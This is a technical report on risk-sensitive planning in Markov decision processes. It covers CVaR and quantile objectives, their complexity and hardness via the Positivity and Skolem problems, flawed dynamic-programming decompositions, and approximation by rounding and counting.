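For these averages, a policy may need to remember whether it has already settled. One bit of memory is enough if the policy can update it at random. Suppose each attempt to move to a risky region succeeds with a tiny probability ε, and a quarter of all runs should end up there. The policy can give up after each failed attempt with probability about 3ε, which makes giving up three times as likely as succeeding. A policy that cannot update its memory at random has to count its attempts instead. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, it needs exponentially many memory states in n, although the model has only three states.

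### The penalty for mixing

CVaR behaves unusually when a policy randomises. Suppose one action gives a reward of 5 for certain, and another gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A third option is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin.

| Choice | Pays 0 | Pays 5 | Pays 10 | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Gamble | 10% | 0% | 90% | 5 |
| Fair coin | 5% | 50% | 45% | 3.75 |

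The worst 20% of the gamble consists of 10 percentage points at 0 and 10 at 10, which average to 5. The worst 20% of the coin toss consists of 5 points at 0 and 15 at 5. The gamble has no payoffs of 5, so half of its worst 20% consists of payoffs of 10. Mixing in the sure payoff replaces those 10s with 5s. The CVaR is lowest, about 2.78, when the policy takes the sure payoff with probability 1/9.

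Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts, so some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal when CVaR is the only objective. Randomising can help when the mean must also meet a requirement. At the 5% level, the sure payoff has mean 5 and CVaR 5, while the gamble has mean 9 and CVaR 0. Neither action alone gives a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2, but taking the sure payoff with probability 3/4 and the gamble otherwise gives a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5.

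The penalty for mixing makes the problem NP-hard when a goal can give several types of reward, such as money and time saved, each with its own CVaR requirement. The proof translates a 3SAT formula into a model with one reward type for each variable and one for each clause. A run starts at a random variable, where the policy picks "true" or "false". With probability one half, the run then receives that variable's reward, which is the sure 5 for one answer and the gamble for the other. Otherwise, the run moves to a random clause that the answer satisfies and earns 1 of that clause's reward.

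The CVaR requirement for each variable stops a policy from collecting some reward for every condition in the formula by answering "true" half the time and "false" half the time. With three variables, five runs in six give zero reward in a given variable's dimension, whatever the policy does. The CVaR level should therefore be 5/6 plus a fifth of the remaining 1/6, or about 87%. At this level, either definite answer gives a CVaR of about 0.19, and any mixture of the two gives less. The constants printed in the proof overlook some of the zero rewards, but using the level given here restores the argument. The policy must also achieve a small positive average reward in each condition's dimension. A policy can meet all these requirements exactly when some truth assignment satisfies the formula.

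The problem is NP-complete when the number of currencies is part of the input. For any fixed number, it can be solved in polynomial time because the algorithm can try every combination of candidate VaRs. Requirements on the means alone can be checked in polynomial time for any number of currencies. For long-run averages in several currencies, the upper bounds are weaker. Limits on CVaR and mean together can be checked in polynomial space, and adding quantile limits raises the bound to exponential space. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove no lower bound beyond NP-hardness for either case.

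### From a tail average to an expected penalty

When costs accumulate, a high total is bad and the planner wants a low CVaR. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev turns the tail average into an ordinary expectation. For a random cost X and a level t,

CVaR = min over b of [ b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / t ].

One can think of b as an amount paid in advance, with each unit of actual cost above b charged at an extra 1/t. For the distribution in the first table of this report, at the 40% level, this charge is 2.5 per unit. Paying 5 in advance gives an expected total of 5 + 2.5·1.25 = 8.125, paying 7 gives 7 + 2.5·0.35 = 7.875, and paying 8 gives 8 + 2.5·0.15 = 8.375. Setting b to the VaR gives the minimum, which is the CVaR.

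The planner must now minimise over both the policy and b. Since both steps are minimisations, their order does not matter, and for a fixed b the expected penalty depends only on the final total. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this in 2011 to find policies with the best CVaR by dynamic programming. As *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) explains, their method adds one number to the state to track what the run has accumulated so far.

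For costs, a convenient choice is the allowance z, the part of b that is still left. Write W(s, z) for the lowest expected overrun from state s with allowance z. Then

W(s, z) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, z − c(s, a)),

and at a goal W is max(−z, 0). The lowest CVaR from the starting state s₀ is the minimum of b + W(s₀, b)/t over all b. Once the allowance is used up, every further unit of cost adds exactly one unit to the overrun. From then on the best policy simply minimises the expected remaining cost, so the table only has to cover positive allowances.

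This policy can differ sharply from the one most likely to stay within a budget. In the earlier model, the budget is 5, the first step costs 1 or 3, and the planner then chooses between a safe cost of 3 and a gamble on 1 or 6. The policy most likely to stay within the budget gambles after a first cost of 3. A quarter of its runs cost 9, so its CVaR at the 25% level is 9, whereas always choosing the safe action gives a CVaR of 6. With b = 6, a first cost of 3 leaves an allowance of 3, so the safe action has no overrun and the gamble has an expected overrun of 1.5.

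For each b, this is an ordinary expected-cost problem on the expanded state space, so a deterministic policy is optimal. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) states this for runs with a fixed number of steps. Meggendorfer left it as a conjecture for runs that continue until they reach a goal, but the same argument covers those runs when costs are positive integers. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same expanded state for other static risk measures, which apply once to the total.

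If the payoff depends only on the state where the run stops, the allowance stays constant and the policy need not track it. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that if the only decision is when to stop, the best rule depends only on the time and current state. It also notes that reapplying CVaR at every step generally changes the objective.

### Exponentially large quantiles

For a fixed policy, Meggendorfer gives a simple formula. If the VaR at level t is n, then

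CVaR = n + Eₙ/t,

where Eₙ is the expected cost still to come once the running total reaches n. It is an average over all runs, and runs that have already finished count as zero. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with b = n.

In the earlier task, each attempt costs 3 and succeeds with probability 1/4. The probability that a run is still going after k attempts is (3/4)ᵏ. This first falls below 10% after nine attempts, so the VaR at the 10% level is 27. At that point about 7.5% of runs are still going, and each has an expected remaining cost of 12. Eₙ is therefore about 0.90, and the CVaR is about 27 + 0.90/0.1 = 36.

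Repeated squaring finds n and Eₙ with a polynomial number of arithmetic operations, but the exact numbers may have exponentially many digits, as they do in budget checks.

The VaR can be exponentially large even if every step costs 1, so the exponential growth in Haase and Kiefer's formula for a sufficient budget is unavoidable. Meggendorfer's example is a chain that finishes only after n successful random draws in a row and restarts after any failure, with waiting states that give every round the same length. With forty fair coin tosses, about one round in a trillion succeeds. The median run then takes about 760 billion rounds, or some 3·10¹³ steps, although the model has only about eighty states.

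### Counting exponentially many rounds

The same chain shows that an optimal policy may need a very large memory. Suppose winning all the draws leads to one last decision instead of the goal. A safe action reaches the goal in exactly 12 steps. A gamble takes 21 steps half the time and at most 2 steps otherwise, so it is slightly faster on average. The rounds are long enough that every run reaching this decision in one round gets to the goal before any run from the next round reaches the decision.

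Runs that arrive early finish before the VaR and do not count towards the CVaR, so the choice of action in those runs does not affect it. Runs that arrive late all belong to the worst fraction, and for them only the average matters, so the gamble is better. One group in between straddles the VaR. If half of this group belongs to the worst fraction, the runs in that half each take 21 steps under the gamble but only 12 under the safe action. The best policy therefore takes the safe action for this group and gambles for all later ones. To recognise the group, the policy has to count exponentially many rounds.

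### Two exact algorithms

Meggendorfer shows that finding the policies with the lowest VaR and then picking the one with the mildest tail can fail to minimize CVaR. Suppose that one action always costs 10, and another costs 5 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. At the 15% level, the second action has the lower VaR (5 against 10) and the lower mean (8.5 against 10). But its CVaR is (0.1·40 + 0.05·5)/0.15, or about 28, compared with 10 for the first action.

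Meggendorfer's first algorithm therefore tries every possible VaR. For each candidate n, it adds the running total, tracked up to n, to each state and solves a linear program. The variables are flows through these expanded states, and a constraint requires at least a fraction 1 − t of runs to finish with a total of at most n. The program minimises the expected cost beyond n, assuming the policy minimises expected cost once the total exceeds n. If the minimum is E, some policy has a CVaR of at most n + E/t.

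The algorithm can stop searching once n exceeds the lowest CVaR it has found, because the VaR of the best policy is at most that policy's CVaR, which is at most the CVaR of any policy found so far. Some policy has an at most exponentially large CVaR, so the algorithm solves at most exponentially many linear programs of exponential size and takes exponential time in total. If the best CVaR is small, the algorithm takes only polynomial time.

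The other algorithm replaces the linear programs with value iteration. For each state and each n, it stores every achievable trade-off between the probability of finishing within n and the expected cost beyond n. These trade-offs form a convex polygon. The algorithm computes a state's polygon by averaging the polygons of its successors for each action, then taking the convex hull over all actions. The algorithm also takes exponential time in the worst case, but one pass gives the best CVaR for many levels.

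By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a planner who wants only the lowest CVaR needs just the lowest expected cost beyond n, so the table W(s, z) can store one number in place of each polygon. The planner need not exclude policies whose probability of finishing within n is too low, because n + E/t overestimates their CVaR. The table still has exponentially many entries when the VaR is exponentially large.

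*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) treats the mirror-image problem, in which runs collect non-negative rewards and the worst runs collect the least. The method uses a total K so high that no run reaching K can belong to the worst fraction. Each pair of a goal and a total below K becomes a goal with that total as its payoff, and any run that reaches K ends with payoff K. The linear program for single payoffs then solves the problem. The policy's choices after a run reaches K do not affect the CVaR, whereas with costs only the runs beyond the VaR count toward it.

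The paper describes this method as pseudo-polynomial. But in the chain with forty coin tosses, K must be in the trillions for the worst half of runs, even though every reward is 1. Piribauer and Baier later make the safer claim that the problem is solvable in exponential time.

### Lower bounds

Meggendorfer conjectures that finding the best CVaR of the total cost is EXPTIME-complete, but proves only the upper bound, that the problem can be solved in exponential time. One obstacle to proving hardness is that the techniques Balaji and colleagues used for runs with a step limit do not carry over to models with a proper policy. Even a proof that finding the best VaR is hard would not be enough, because it may be possible to find the best CVaR without finding a VaR.

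For a fixed policy, the VaR cannot be avoided in this way, because two exact CVaRs at neighbouring levels always determine a quantile. For example, the four stages from the budget check, with costs of 3, 5, 6 and 7, give sixteen equally likely totals, the largest of which are 21, 18, 16, 15 and 14. The CVaR at level 4/16 is the average of the four largest totals, 17.5, and the CVaR at level 5/16 is the average of the five largest, 16.8. The fifth-largest total is therefore 5·16.8 − 4·17.5 = 14.

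A method that only decides whether the CVaR is at most a given number would be enough, since binary search can use it to find the exact value. A polynomial-time algorithm for CVaR would therefore give one for budget checks, and hence for every problem in PP. This holds even when the model has no cycles and the policy has no choices. The calculation doesn't extend to optimal policies, because the lowest CVaRs at two neighbouring levels may belong to different policies.

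The exact complexity of computing the best CVaR is still open for non-negative costs. If costs can also be negative, no algorithm is known, and Piribauer and Baier show that any such algorithm would solve the positivity problem.

### A risk level in place of the running total

When costs are fractional or discounted, the running total may take a continuous range of values with no convenient bound. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed instead tracking a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Many later algorithms use this idea.

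It rests on a decomposition of CVaR by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. The worst fraction t of all runs must be spread over the possible next states in some way. Let y(s′) be the fraction of the runs through s′ that belong to it. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must be t. For payoffs, where low outcomes are bad,

CVaR at level t = min over y of Σ P(s′) · (y(s′)/t) · [ CVaR from s′ at level y(s′) ].

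The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy. To optimise, Chow and colleagues let the policy choose the best action separately for each state and level. Hau, Delage and colleagues prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this can give the wrong answer.

In the counterexample, a run starts in state A or B with equal probability. State B pays 10. In A, the policy can take a safe payoff of 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The goal is to maximize CVaR at level 0.5. Since A and B are equally likely, the CVaR levels assigned to them must add up to 1.

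| Level in A | Level in B | Value if safe | Value if gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | −14 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

A real policy has to commit to an action, and its CVaR is the lowest value over all splits of the risk levels. That is 0 for the safe action and −14 for the gamble, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The dynamic program instead picks the better action for each split and then takes the lowest result, which gives 4, a value no policy achieves. It has swapped the maximum and the minimum, as if the policy could see which runs will count as bad before choosing. The error remains even with exact risk levels, so a finer grid does not help.

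Hau and colleagues point out that this refutes optimality claims in several published papers and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods based on the running total are unaffected. A similar decomposition works for VaR, even for optimisation, because its formula takes a maximum over the levels, and the order of two maximisations doesn't change the result.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to inconsistent risk levels. Their example is another model, with two equally likely states and a starting level of 0.5. The dynamic program returns a policy that takes a certain action in one of these states whenever the level is at most 0.5, and it assumes that the level there is 0.5. But under this action, the worst half of all runs is exactly the runs through that state, so the level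 should be 1, where the policy would take a different action. They prove that the program's value for a policy is never below the true CVaR of its payoff, and that the two are equal if and only if some consistent assignment of levels exists.

Godbout and Durand also disprove a supposed advantage of the method, that a single policy based on risk levels could be optimal for every starting level. In the same model, the best action in one state changes twice as the starting level rises, at 0.375 and at 0.6875. The optimal policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach that state with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. With integer costs, the table W(s, z) avoids this conflict because it contains the best action for every allowance, and changing the starting level changes only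 the initial allowance b.

The running total also has a drawback for programs that learn by trial and error. The penalty in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula depends on the final total, so the learner gets little indication of which earlier actions caused the penalty. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* proposes a different recursion on the expanded states to address this.

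## Costs that can be negative as well as positive

Some steps have a negative cost, such as when a battery recharges during a trip or a trader has a profitable day. Linear programming still finds the optimal expected total in polynomial time, as long as that optimum is finite. But the exponential-time algorithms for threshold probabilities and CVaR no longer work, and nobody knows of an algorithm, however slow, that could replace them.

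Those algorithms track the running total only up to some limit, which works because non-negative costs never lower the total. If costs can also be negative, a run that is over budget may still recover, and its chances depend on how far over it is. The totals to track then have no limit, so the expanded state space is infinite. A fixed number of steps would restore the limit, so the difficulty arises only when runs can be arbitrarily long.

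When costs can be negative, exact answers can also be irrational, even in a model with a single state and no choices. Suppose each step earns 1 or costs 2 with equal probability, and let x be the probability that the total cost ever falls below 0. This happens on the first step with probability 1/2. Otherwise the total cost is 2 and has to fall by one unit three times, each time with probability x. So x = 1/2 + x³/2, and the solution that applies here is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* notes that similar threshold probabilities can be irrational even in Markov chains.

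Piribauer and Baier (2019) proved in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* that optimal values can be irrational and optimal policies can need infinite memory for two variants of the expected total. Both variants apply to models in which a run may never reach the goal. The partial expectation counts such a run as 0, and the conditional expectation leaves it out of the average. The running total matters for both because a run that misses the goal loses its total.

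### The signs of a sequence

In the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …, each term is the previous one minus the one before it. This rule is a linear recurrence of order 2, since it uses two earlier terms. A recurrence of order k has the form

uₙ₊ₖ = α₁·uₙ₊ₖ₋₁ + … + αₖ·uₙ,

with fixed rational coefficients and k given starting terms. The Skolem problem asks whether such a sequence contains a 0. The Positivity problem asks whether all its terms are non-negative. The example contains a 0 in third place and a negative term in fourth place.

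Computing the sequence term by term will eventually find a negative term if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and nobody knows a general rule for when to give up.

The example is easy because it repeats after six terms. Counting from 0, its n-th term is (2/√3)·sin((n + 1)·60°), so each step is a sixth of a full turn. Higher-order recurrences can combine several rotations that never return to the same position. The sign of a term may then depend on how closely these rotations cancel.

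An algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem. If the terms uₙ of a linear recurrence are all integers, the numbers uₙ² − 1 also follow a linear recurrence, and uₙ² − 1 is negative exactly when uₙ is 0.

### Building a recurrence into a model

When costs can be negative as well as positive, Piribauer and Baier prove that deciding whether some policy keeps the total below 0 with probability strictly above a given number θ is at least as hard as Positivity. The same is true of deciding whether some policy keeps the total below 0 with probability strictly below θ. Both results extend to any other budget by adding a first step with a suitable cost. They proved the corresponding result for CVaR in 2020 and added threshold probabilities and quantiles in the 2024 extended version.

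The sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, … illustrates their reduction. Its terms must first be small enough to serve as differences between probabilities. Multiplying the n-th term, counting from n = 0, by (1/4)·(1/5)ⁿ preserves all signs and gives 0.25, 0.05, 0, −0.002, −0.0004, 0, and so on. Each term is then 0.2 times the previous one minus 0.04 times the one before that.

A transition can't have probability −0.04, so the model uses two states, A and B, and represents each term as a difference between them. Both states have an action "continue":

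- From A, the run returns to A with probability 0.2 while the total falls by 1, and moves to B with probability 0.04 while the total falls by 2. Otherwise it ends with the total unchanged.
- From B, the same happens with A and B exchanged.

Write V(A, r) for the best probability of ending below 0 from state A with a running total of r, and V(B, r) likewise. If continuing is the best action in both states and r is at least 2, then

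V(A, r) = 0.2·V(A, r − 1) + 0.04·V(B, r − 2),
V(B, r) = 0.2·V(B, r − 1) + 0.04·V(A, r − 2).

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference V(A, r) − V(B, r) follows the recurrence. The minus sign comes from swapping A and B in the last term.

A second part of the model sets the two starting terms. Each state has two exits, and both end the run. The first exit lowers the total by 1 with probability 2/3 from B and 2/3 + 0.25 from A. The second lowers it by 2 with probability 1/3 from B and 1/3 + 0.05 from A. If an exit fails, the total doesn't change. At a total of 0, the first exit is best because it is more likely to bring the total below 0. At a total of 1, only the second exit can bring the total below 0, and it is better than continuing, which ends the run unsuccessfully with probability 0.76. At a total of 2 or more, neither exit can succeed, so the policy has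 to continue.

| Running total r | V(A, r) | V(B, r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9167 | 0.6667 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3333 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1033 | 0.1033 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0340 | 0.0360 | −0.002 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 0.0113 | −0.0004 |

The last part to describe comes at the start of the run. It adds 1 to the total and tosses a coin, and repeats both steps until the coin lands heads. The total is then r with probability (1/2)ʳ, for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The policy then chooses between A and B. A is at least as good as B exactly when the r-th term of the sequence is not negative, so we can read the sign of that term from the best choice. In the example, B is better when the total is 3 or 4.

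Let θ be the probability of success for the policy that always chooses A and acts optimally afterwards. This is an infinite sum, but its terms follow a linear rule, so a small system of linear equations gives its exact value in polynomial time. Here θ is about 0.2226. Choosing B at totals of 3 and 4 raises the probability by 0.000275. In general, some policy beats θ exactly when the sequence has a negative term. (A negative starting term needs no model to find it.)

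The best policy in this example also needs infinite memory, because it has to recognise when the total has fallen to 0 or 1, however high the total was at the start. For a recurrence of order k, the construction has k exits in each state and lets the total fall by up to k in one step, so the step costs stay small. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from numbers with many digits, and a pseudo-polynomial algorithm would not avoid it.

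The result for quantiles follows from a version of the model in which the planner minimizes the probability that the total ends below 0. For the corresponding θ, the total is at most −1 with probability at least θ under every policy if and only if no term of the sequence is negative. An algorithm that computes the smallest budget that covers the total with probability at least θ under every policy would therefore decide Positivity.

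### CVaR, reserves and stopping times

For CVaR, Piribauer and Baier first make the VaR independent of the policy. They add a new starting state from which two thirds of runs go straight to the goal at no cost and one third enter the original model. The VaR at the 50% level is then 0 under every policy. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the CVaR is twice the expected overrun above 0, which is two thirds of the expected overrun in the original model. The CVaR is now an expected penalty that depends on the final total, so the equations for V apply again, with minimum in place of maximum. Only the exits from states A and B need new costs and probabilities. Deciding whether some policy has a CVaR strictly below a given bound is therefore at least as hard as Positivity. (For rewards, where low totals are bad, the question is whether the best CVaR lies strictly above a bound.) The same argument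 works at the 1% level if fewer than 1% of runs enter the original model.

The running total may also represent a reserve, such as a battery's charge. An energy objective requires that the reserve never fall below 0. In the model above, the total can only fall after the choice between A and B, so it ends below 0 exactly when it has ever been below 0. Comparing the highest probability of never running out with a bound is therefore just as hard.

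Computer scientists study the same question in one-counter MDPs, where each step raises a counter by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, and the process terminates when the counter drops below 0. The counter can record, for instance, how many calls of a recursive program are still open. Since k falls by 1 can replace a fall by k, comparing the best termination probability with a bound is also at least as hard as Positivity.

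Even an average can be this hard to check when the running total determines when a run stops. Piribauer and Baier modify the model so that every run terminates, but runs that would not have terminated in the original model take three steps longer. If p is the probability of such a run, the expected number of steps is 8 + 3p. Comparing the maximum expected number of steps with a bound is therefore equivalent to comparing the minimum termination probability in the original model with a corresponding bound.

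Deciding whether the partial expectation can exceed θ is also hard, by a similar construction. It reduces to the same question about the conditional expectation, which is therefore hard as well. The reduction sends half of all runs straight to the goal with a total of 0 and adds θ to the total of every other run that reaches it. If a policy originally has partial expectation E and reaches the goal with probability q, its new conditional expectation is (E + q·θ)/(1 + q), which exceeds θ exactly when E does.

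The problem can be hard even without negative numbers. Piribauer and Baier also treat a model with two kinds of non-negative reward, in which a run receives one total if it ends in success and the other if it ends in failure. They start from a model in which every step's reward is at least −k and the expected length of a run is the same under every policy. They then add k to each step's reward for success and set each step's reward for failure to k. This makes all the rewards non-negative and raises every policy's expected value by the same amount. The difficulty comes from the difference between the two totals, which can rise and fall during a run.

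### Hard, but not proved undecidable

The reductions show that these problems are undecidable if Positivity is undecidable, which nobody has proved. Even if Positivity turns out to be decidable, these problems may not be, because no reduction in the other direction is known. Piribauer and Baier say they know of no natural problem about a finite MDP with a single cost and a single objective that has been proved undecidable.

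The restriction to strict inequalities matters because the best probability in the reduction is always at least θ, which makes it trivial to ask whether it reaches θ. To make that question useful, θ would have to be raised by less than any possible gain from a negative term. A negative term far out in the sequence changes the probability only slightly, so choosing a safe increase would probably require a bound on where the first negative term can occur, and finding such a bound is the core of the Positivity problem.

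The known algorithms for Positivity cover only some recurrences. The n-th term of a recurrence is a combination of the n-th powers of fixed numbers, called its roots. As *Positivity Proofs for Linear Recurrences with Several Dominant Eigenvalues* (2025) recounts, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell proved that Positivity is decidable up to order 5, and up to order 9 if no root is repeated. It is also decidable for any order when one root is larger in size than all the others. An algorithm for all recurrences of order 6 would bring a major breakthrough in Diophantine approximation, the study of how closely fractions can approach other numbers. In this sense, a general method for tail risk with costs of both signs would require new number theory.

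Algorithms for the Skolem problem exist up to order 4. Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, addressed the remaining case at that order, in which the terms may be arbitrary algebraic numbers. At order 5 the problem is open even for integers. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, show that an algorithm for all orders exists if a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture on the gaps between prime numbers is true. Let H be the largest absolute value among the order, the coefficients and the starting terms. Their conjecture implies that, for large enough H, every zero occurs before position e^(H^(10H)), except in sequences that can be split into simpler ones. For H = 12, the exponent 12¹²⁰ already has 130 digits. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence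 Sequences* (2026) therefore calls the algorithm impractical. Luca and colleagues also prove, without any conjecture, that zeros beyond this bound could occur at only a vanishing share of all positions.

A recent advance on prime numbers does not close the gap. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, produced with the AI model Claude, and two groups confirmed it. Cramér had shown that the hypothesis limits the gap after a prime p to roughly √p·log p, but he conjectured a limit near (log p)². For primes around 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 40 billion and 1,700.

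*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) described both problems as open in July, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still described the Skolem problem as open in November. Even a solution to the Skolem problem would not be enough to verify tail risk, because an algorithm that finds a sequence's zeros would not necessarily determine the signs of its other terms.

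### What remains computable

Fixing the policy makes several of these quantities computable again. In a Markov chain, linear algebra gives partial and conditional expectations in polynomial time. Termination probabilities of one-counter Markov chains satisfy polynomial equations, like x = 1/2 + x³/2 in the first example, and Piribauer and Baier cite a method that uses polynomial space to compare these probabilities with a bound, without writing out the irrational number. The reductions need a planner who can react to every possible total, because the choice between A and B tests the sign of each term.

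For a fixed policy, though, it is as hard as Positivity to decide whether there is a number of steps n after which the chain is in a particular state with probability at least p. The probabilities after n steps come from the n-th power of the transition matrix, so their sequence directly follows a linear recurrence.

Even when the planner has choices, it remains decidable whether a requirement can be met with certainty. For one-counter MDPs, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy terminates with probability one. If the process must also terminate in one of several specified states, the known algorithm takes exponential time. In that second case, it is an open problem to decide whether policies can come arbitrarily close to certainty without necessarily attaining it.

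Several of the hard quantities can be approximated. Piribauer and Baier cite algorithms that approximate the best termination probability of a one-counter MDP, and the best expected termination time when termination is certain. For partial and conditional expectations, they give an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the model but only polynomial in the number of digits required. They do not name an approximation algorithm for CVaR.

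An approximation does not always settle a comparison with a bound. If the best probability is 0.2228 and the bound is 0.2226, four correct digits are enough to tell them apart. But if the two are equal, no approximation can rule out a slightly higher value, so the computation can never safely answer no. The two are equal in the models built from sequences without a negative term.

Still, Piribauer and Baier see the approximation algorithms as a reason to hope that the problems are no harder than Positivity. They contrast these problems with those for probabilistic finite automata, which resemble MDPs whose planner cannot see the current state. For these automata, deciding whether the best probability exceeds a bound is undecidable, and no algorithm can even approximate that probability.

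## Approximate answers from rounding and simulation

When costs are never negative, a planner who accepts a small error can avoid much of the hardness. The hardness proofs rely on probabilities extremely close to a threshold, or on totals that miss a target by one unit, and such small differences matter in few real plans. But an approximate method can be wrong about the budget, the probability or both, and the planner has to know which.

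### Rounding the costs

Rounding the cost of every step down to a multiple of a chosen unit δ shrinks the expanded state space. The rounded costs are small integers in units of δ, so the exact method becomes fast.

Rounding lowers the cost of each step by less than δ. If a run takes at most T steps, its true total W and its rounded total W′ therefore satisfy W′ ≤ W ≤ W′ + δT. Every run that stays within the budget B also does so after rounding, and every run that stays within B after rounding has a true total of at most B + δT. So

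P(W ≤ B) ≤ P(W′ ≤ B) ≤ P(W ≤ B + δT).

The computed probability lies between the exact probabilities for budgets B and B + δT. If there are T = 100 steps and the budget may shift by 1%, δ is B/10,000. Each state then needs about 10,000 running totals, whether the budget has five digits or fifty.

Suppose a chain passes through four stages with costs of 3,142, 5,087, 6,219 and 7,034. The run incurs each cost with probability 1/2, and the budget is 10,000.

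| Unit δ | Costs rounded down | Probability | Costs rounded up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 8/16 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6/16 |
| 100 | 31, 50, 62, 70 | 7/16 | 32, 51, 63, 71 | 7/16 |

The true probability is 7/16. With δ = 1,000, rounding down makes the policy look safer than it is, because 3,142 + 7,034 is 10,176 but the rounded costs add up to only 10,000. Rounding up makes the policy look riskier than it is. With δ = 100, rounding down and rounding up both give 7/16, which proves that 7/16 is exact.

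If the planner can still choose a policy, a policy for the true model may react to the exact running total, which the rounded model doesn't contain. Mannor and Tsitsiklis deal with this when they extend their approximate trade-off curve to non-integer rewards. They imagine a planner who sees the exact reward of each step but receives only the rounded one. The digits lost in rounding don't affect later steps, so they are no more useful to this planner than a random number. Every policy in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other that produces the same states and actions and a total within δT, so the bounds above also hold for the best achievable probability.

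Quantiles (VaR) and CVaR are easier to approximate. Rounding lowers the total of every run by at most δT, so it lowers VaR and CVaR by at most δT too. For runs of moderate length, an algorithm can compute either one to within 0.1% of the highest possible total in polynomial time.

A threshold probability can change much more, because many totals may cluster just above the budget. Suppose a run passes through 21 stages, each of which costs 1,000,001 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, and the budget is 10,000,000. Nine costs fit within the budget, but ten exceed it by 10, so the probability of staying within the budget is about 33%. Rounding with δ = 10 reduces each cost to 1,000,000, so ten fit and the computed probability is 50%, which would be correct for a budget of 10,000,010. Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for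 Counting Knapsack Solutions*, point out that even an exponentially small change in the budget can change the number of selections that fit by a constant factor.

A traveller who wants to arrive within an hour is barely affected if the guarantee is for an hour and two seconds. If the budget is the exact capacity of a fuel tank, rounding fuel consumption up is safer.

The bound also needs a limit on the number of steps. In the task where each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, only about one run in 100,000 is still going after 40 attempts, so stopping runs at that point adds an error of about 0.00001. But the earlier chain repeats rounds of forty coin tosses each until every toss in a round succeeds. A typical run takes tens of trillions of steps, so no practical cut-off exists.

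### Additive and relative error

An estimate of a probability p has an additive error of at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε, and a relative error of at most ε if it lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p. The difference matters most when p is the probability of a rare failure.

Suppose a policy must keep the probability that the total exceeds the budget to at most one in a million. If a method with an additive error of 0.001 returns 0, the true failure probability may still be one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit. A method with a relative error of 10% can return 0 only if failure is impossible, and an estimate of 0.8 in a million is enough to prove that the policy meets the limit.

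The relative error has to be measured against the failure probability. If the success probability is 99.9999%, an estimate of it with a relative error of 1% is useless, because it can be off by almost 0.01, while the failure probability is only 0.000001.

Estimating a probability to within an extremely small additive error is as hard as computing it exactly. A chain that adds each of m numbers with probability 1/2 stays within its budget with a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵐ. An estimate with an additive error of less than half of 1/2ᵐ would therefore reveal the exact value, which is PP-hard to compute. A relative error of 1% is a much weaker requirement.

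### Counting affordable selections

#Knapsack is the problem of counting the selections from a list that fit within a budget. In 2010 two groups independently found deterministic algorithms that approximate this count to within any relative error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the input.

The usual table records how many selections fit within each budget. The algorithm of Stefankovic and colleagues records the smallest budget within which a given number of selections fit. For the list 3, 5, 6, 7, seven selections need a budget of 9, eight need 10 and eleven need 13. The algorithm keeps only some of the possible counts, each larger than the one before by a factor of 1 + ε/(n + 1), where n is the length of the list. Because it rounds only the counts, clusters of totals near the budget do not increase the error. Each number on the list adds at most one such factor of error, and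 the factors multiply to about 1 + ε. For 100 numbers and an error of 1%, the table needs about 700,000 counts per row, however many digits the numbers have.

*Counting approximately-shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs* (2013) uses the same kind of table to count the paths up to a given length in a network without cycles.

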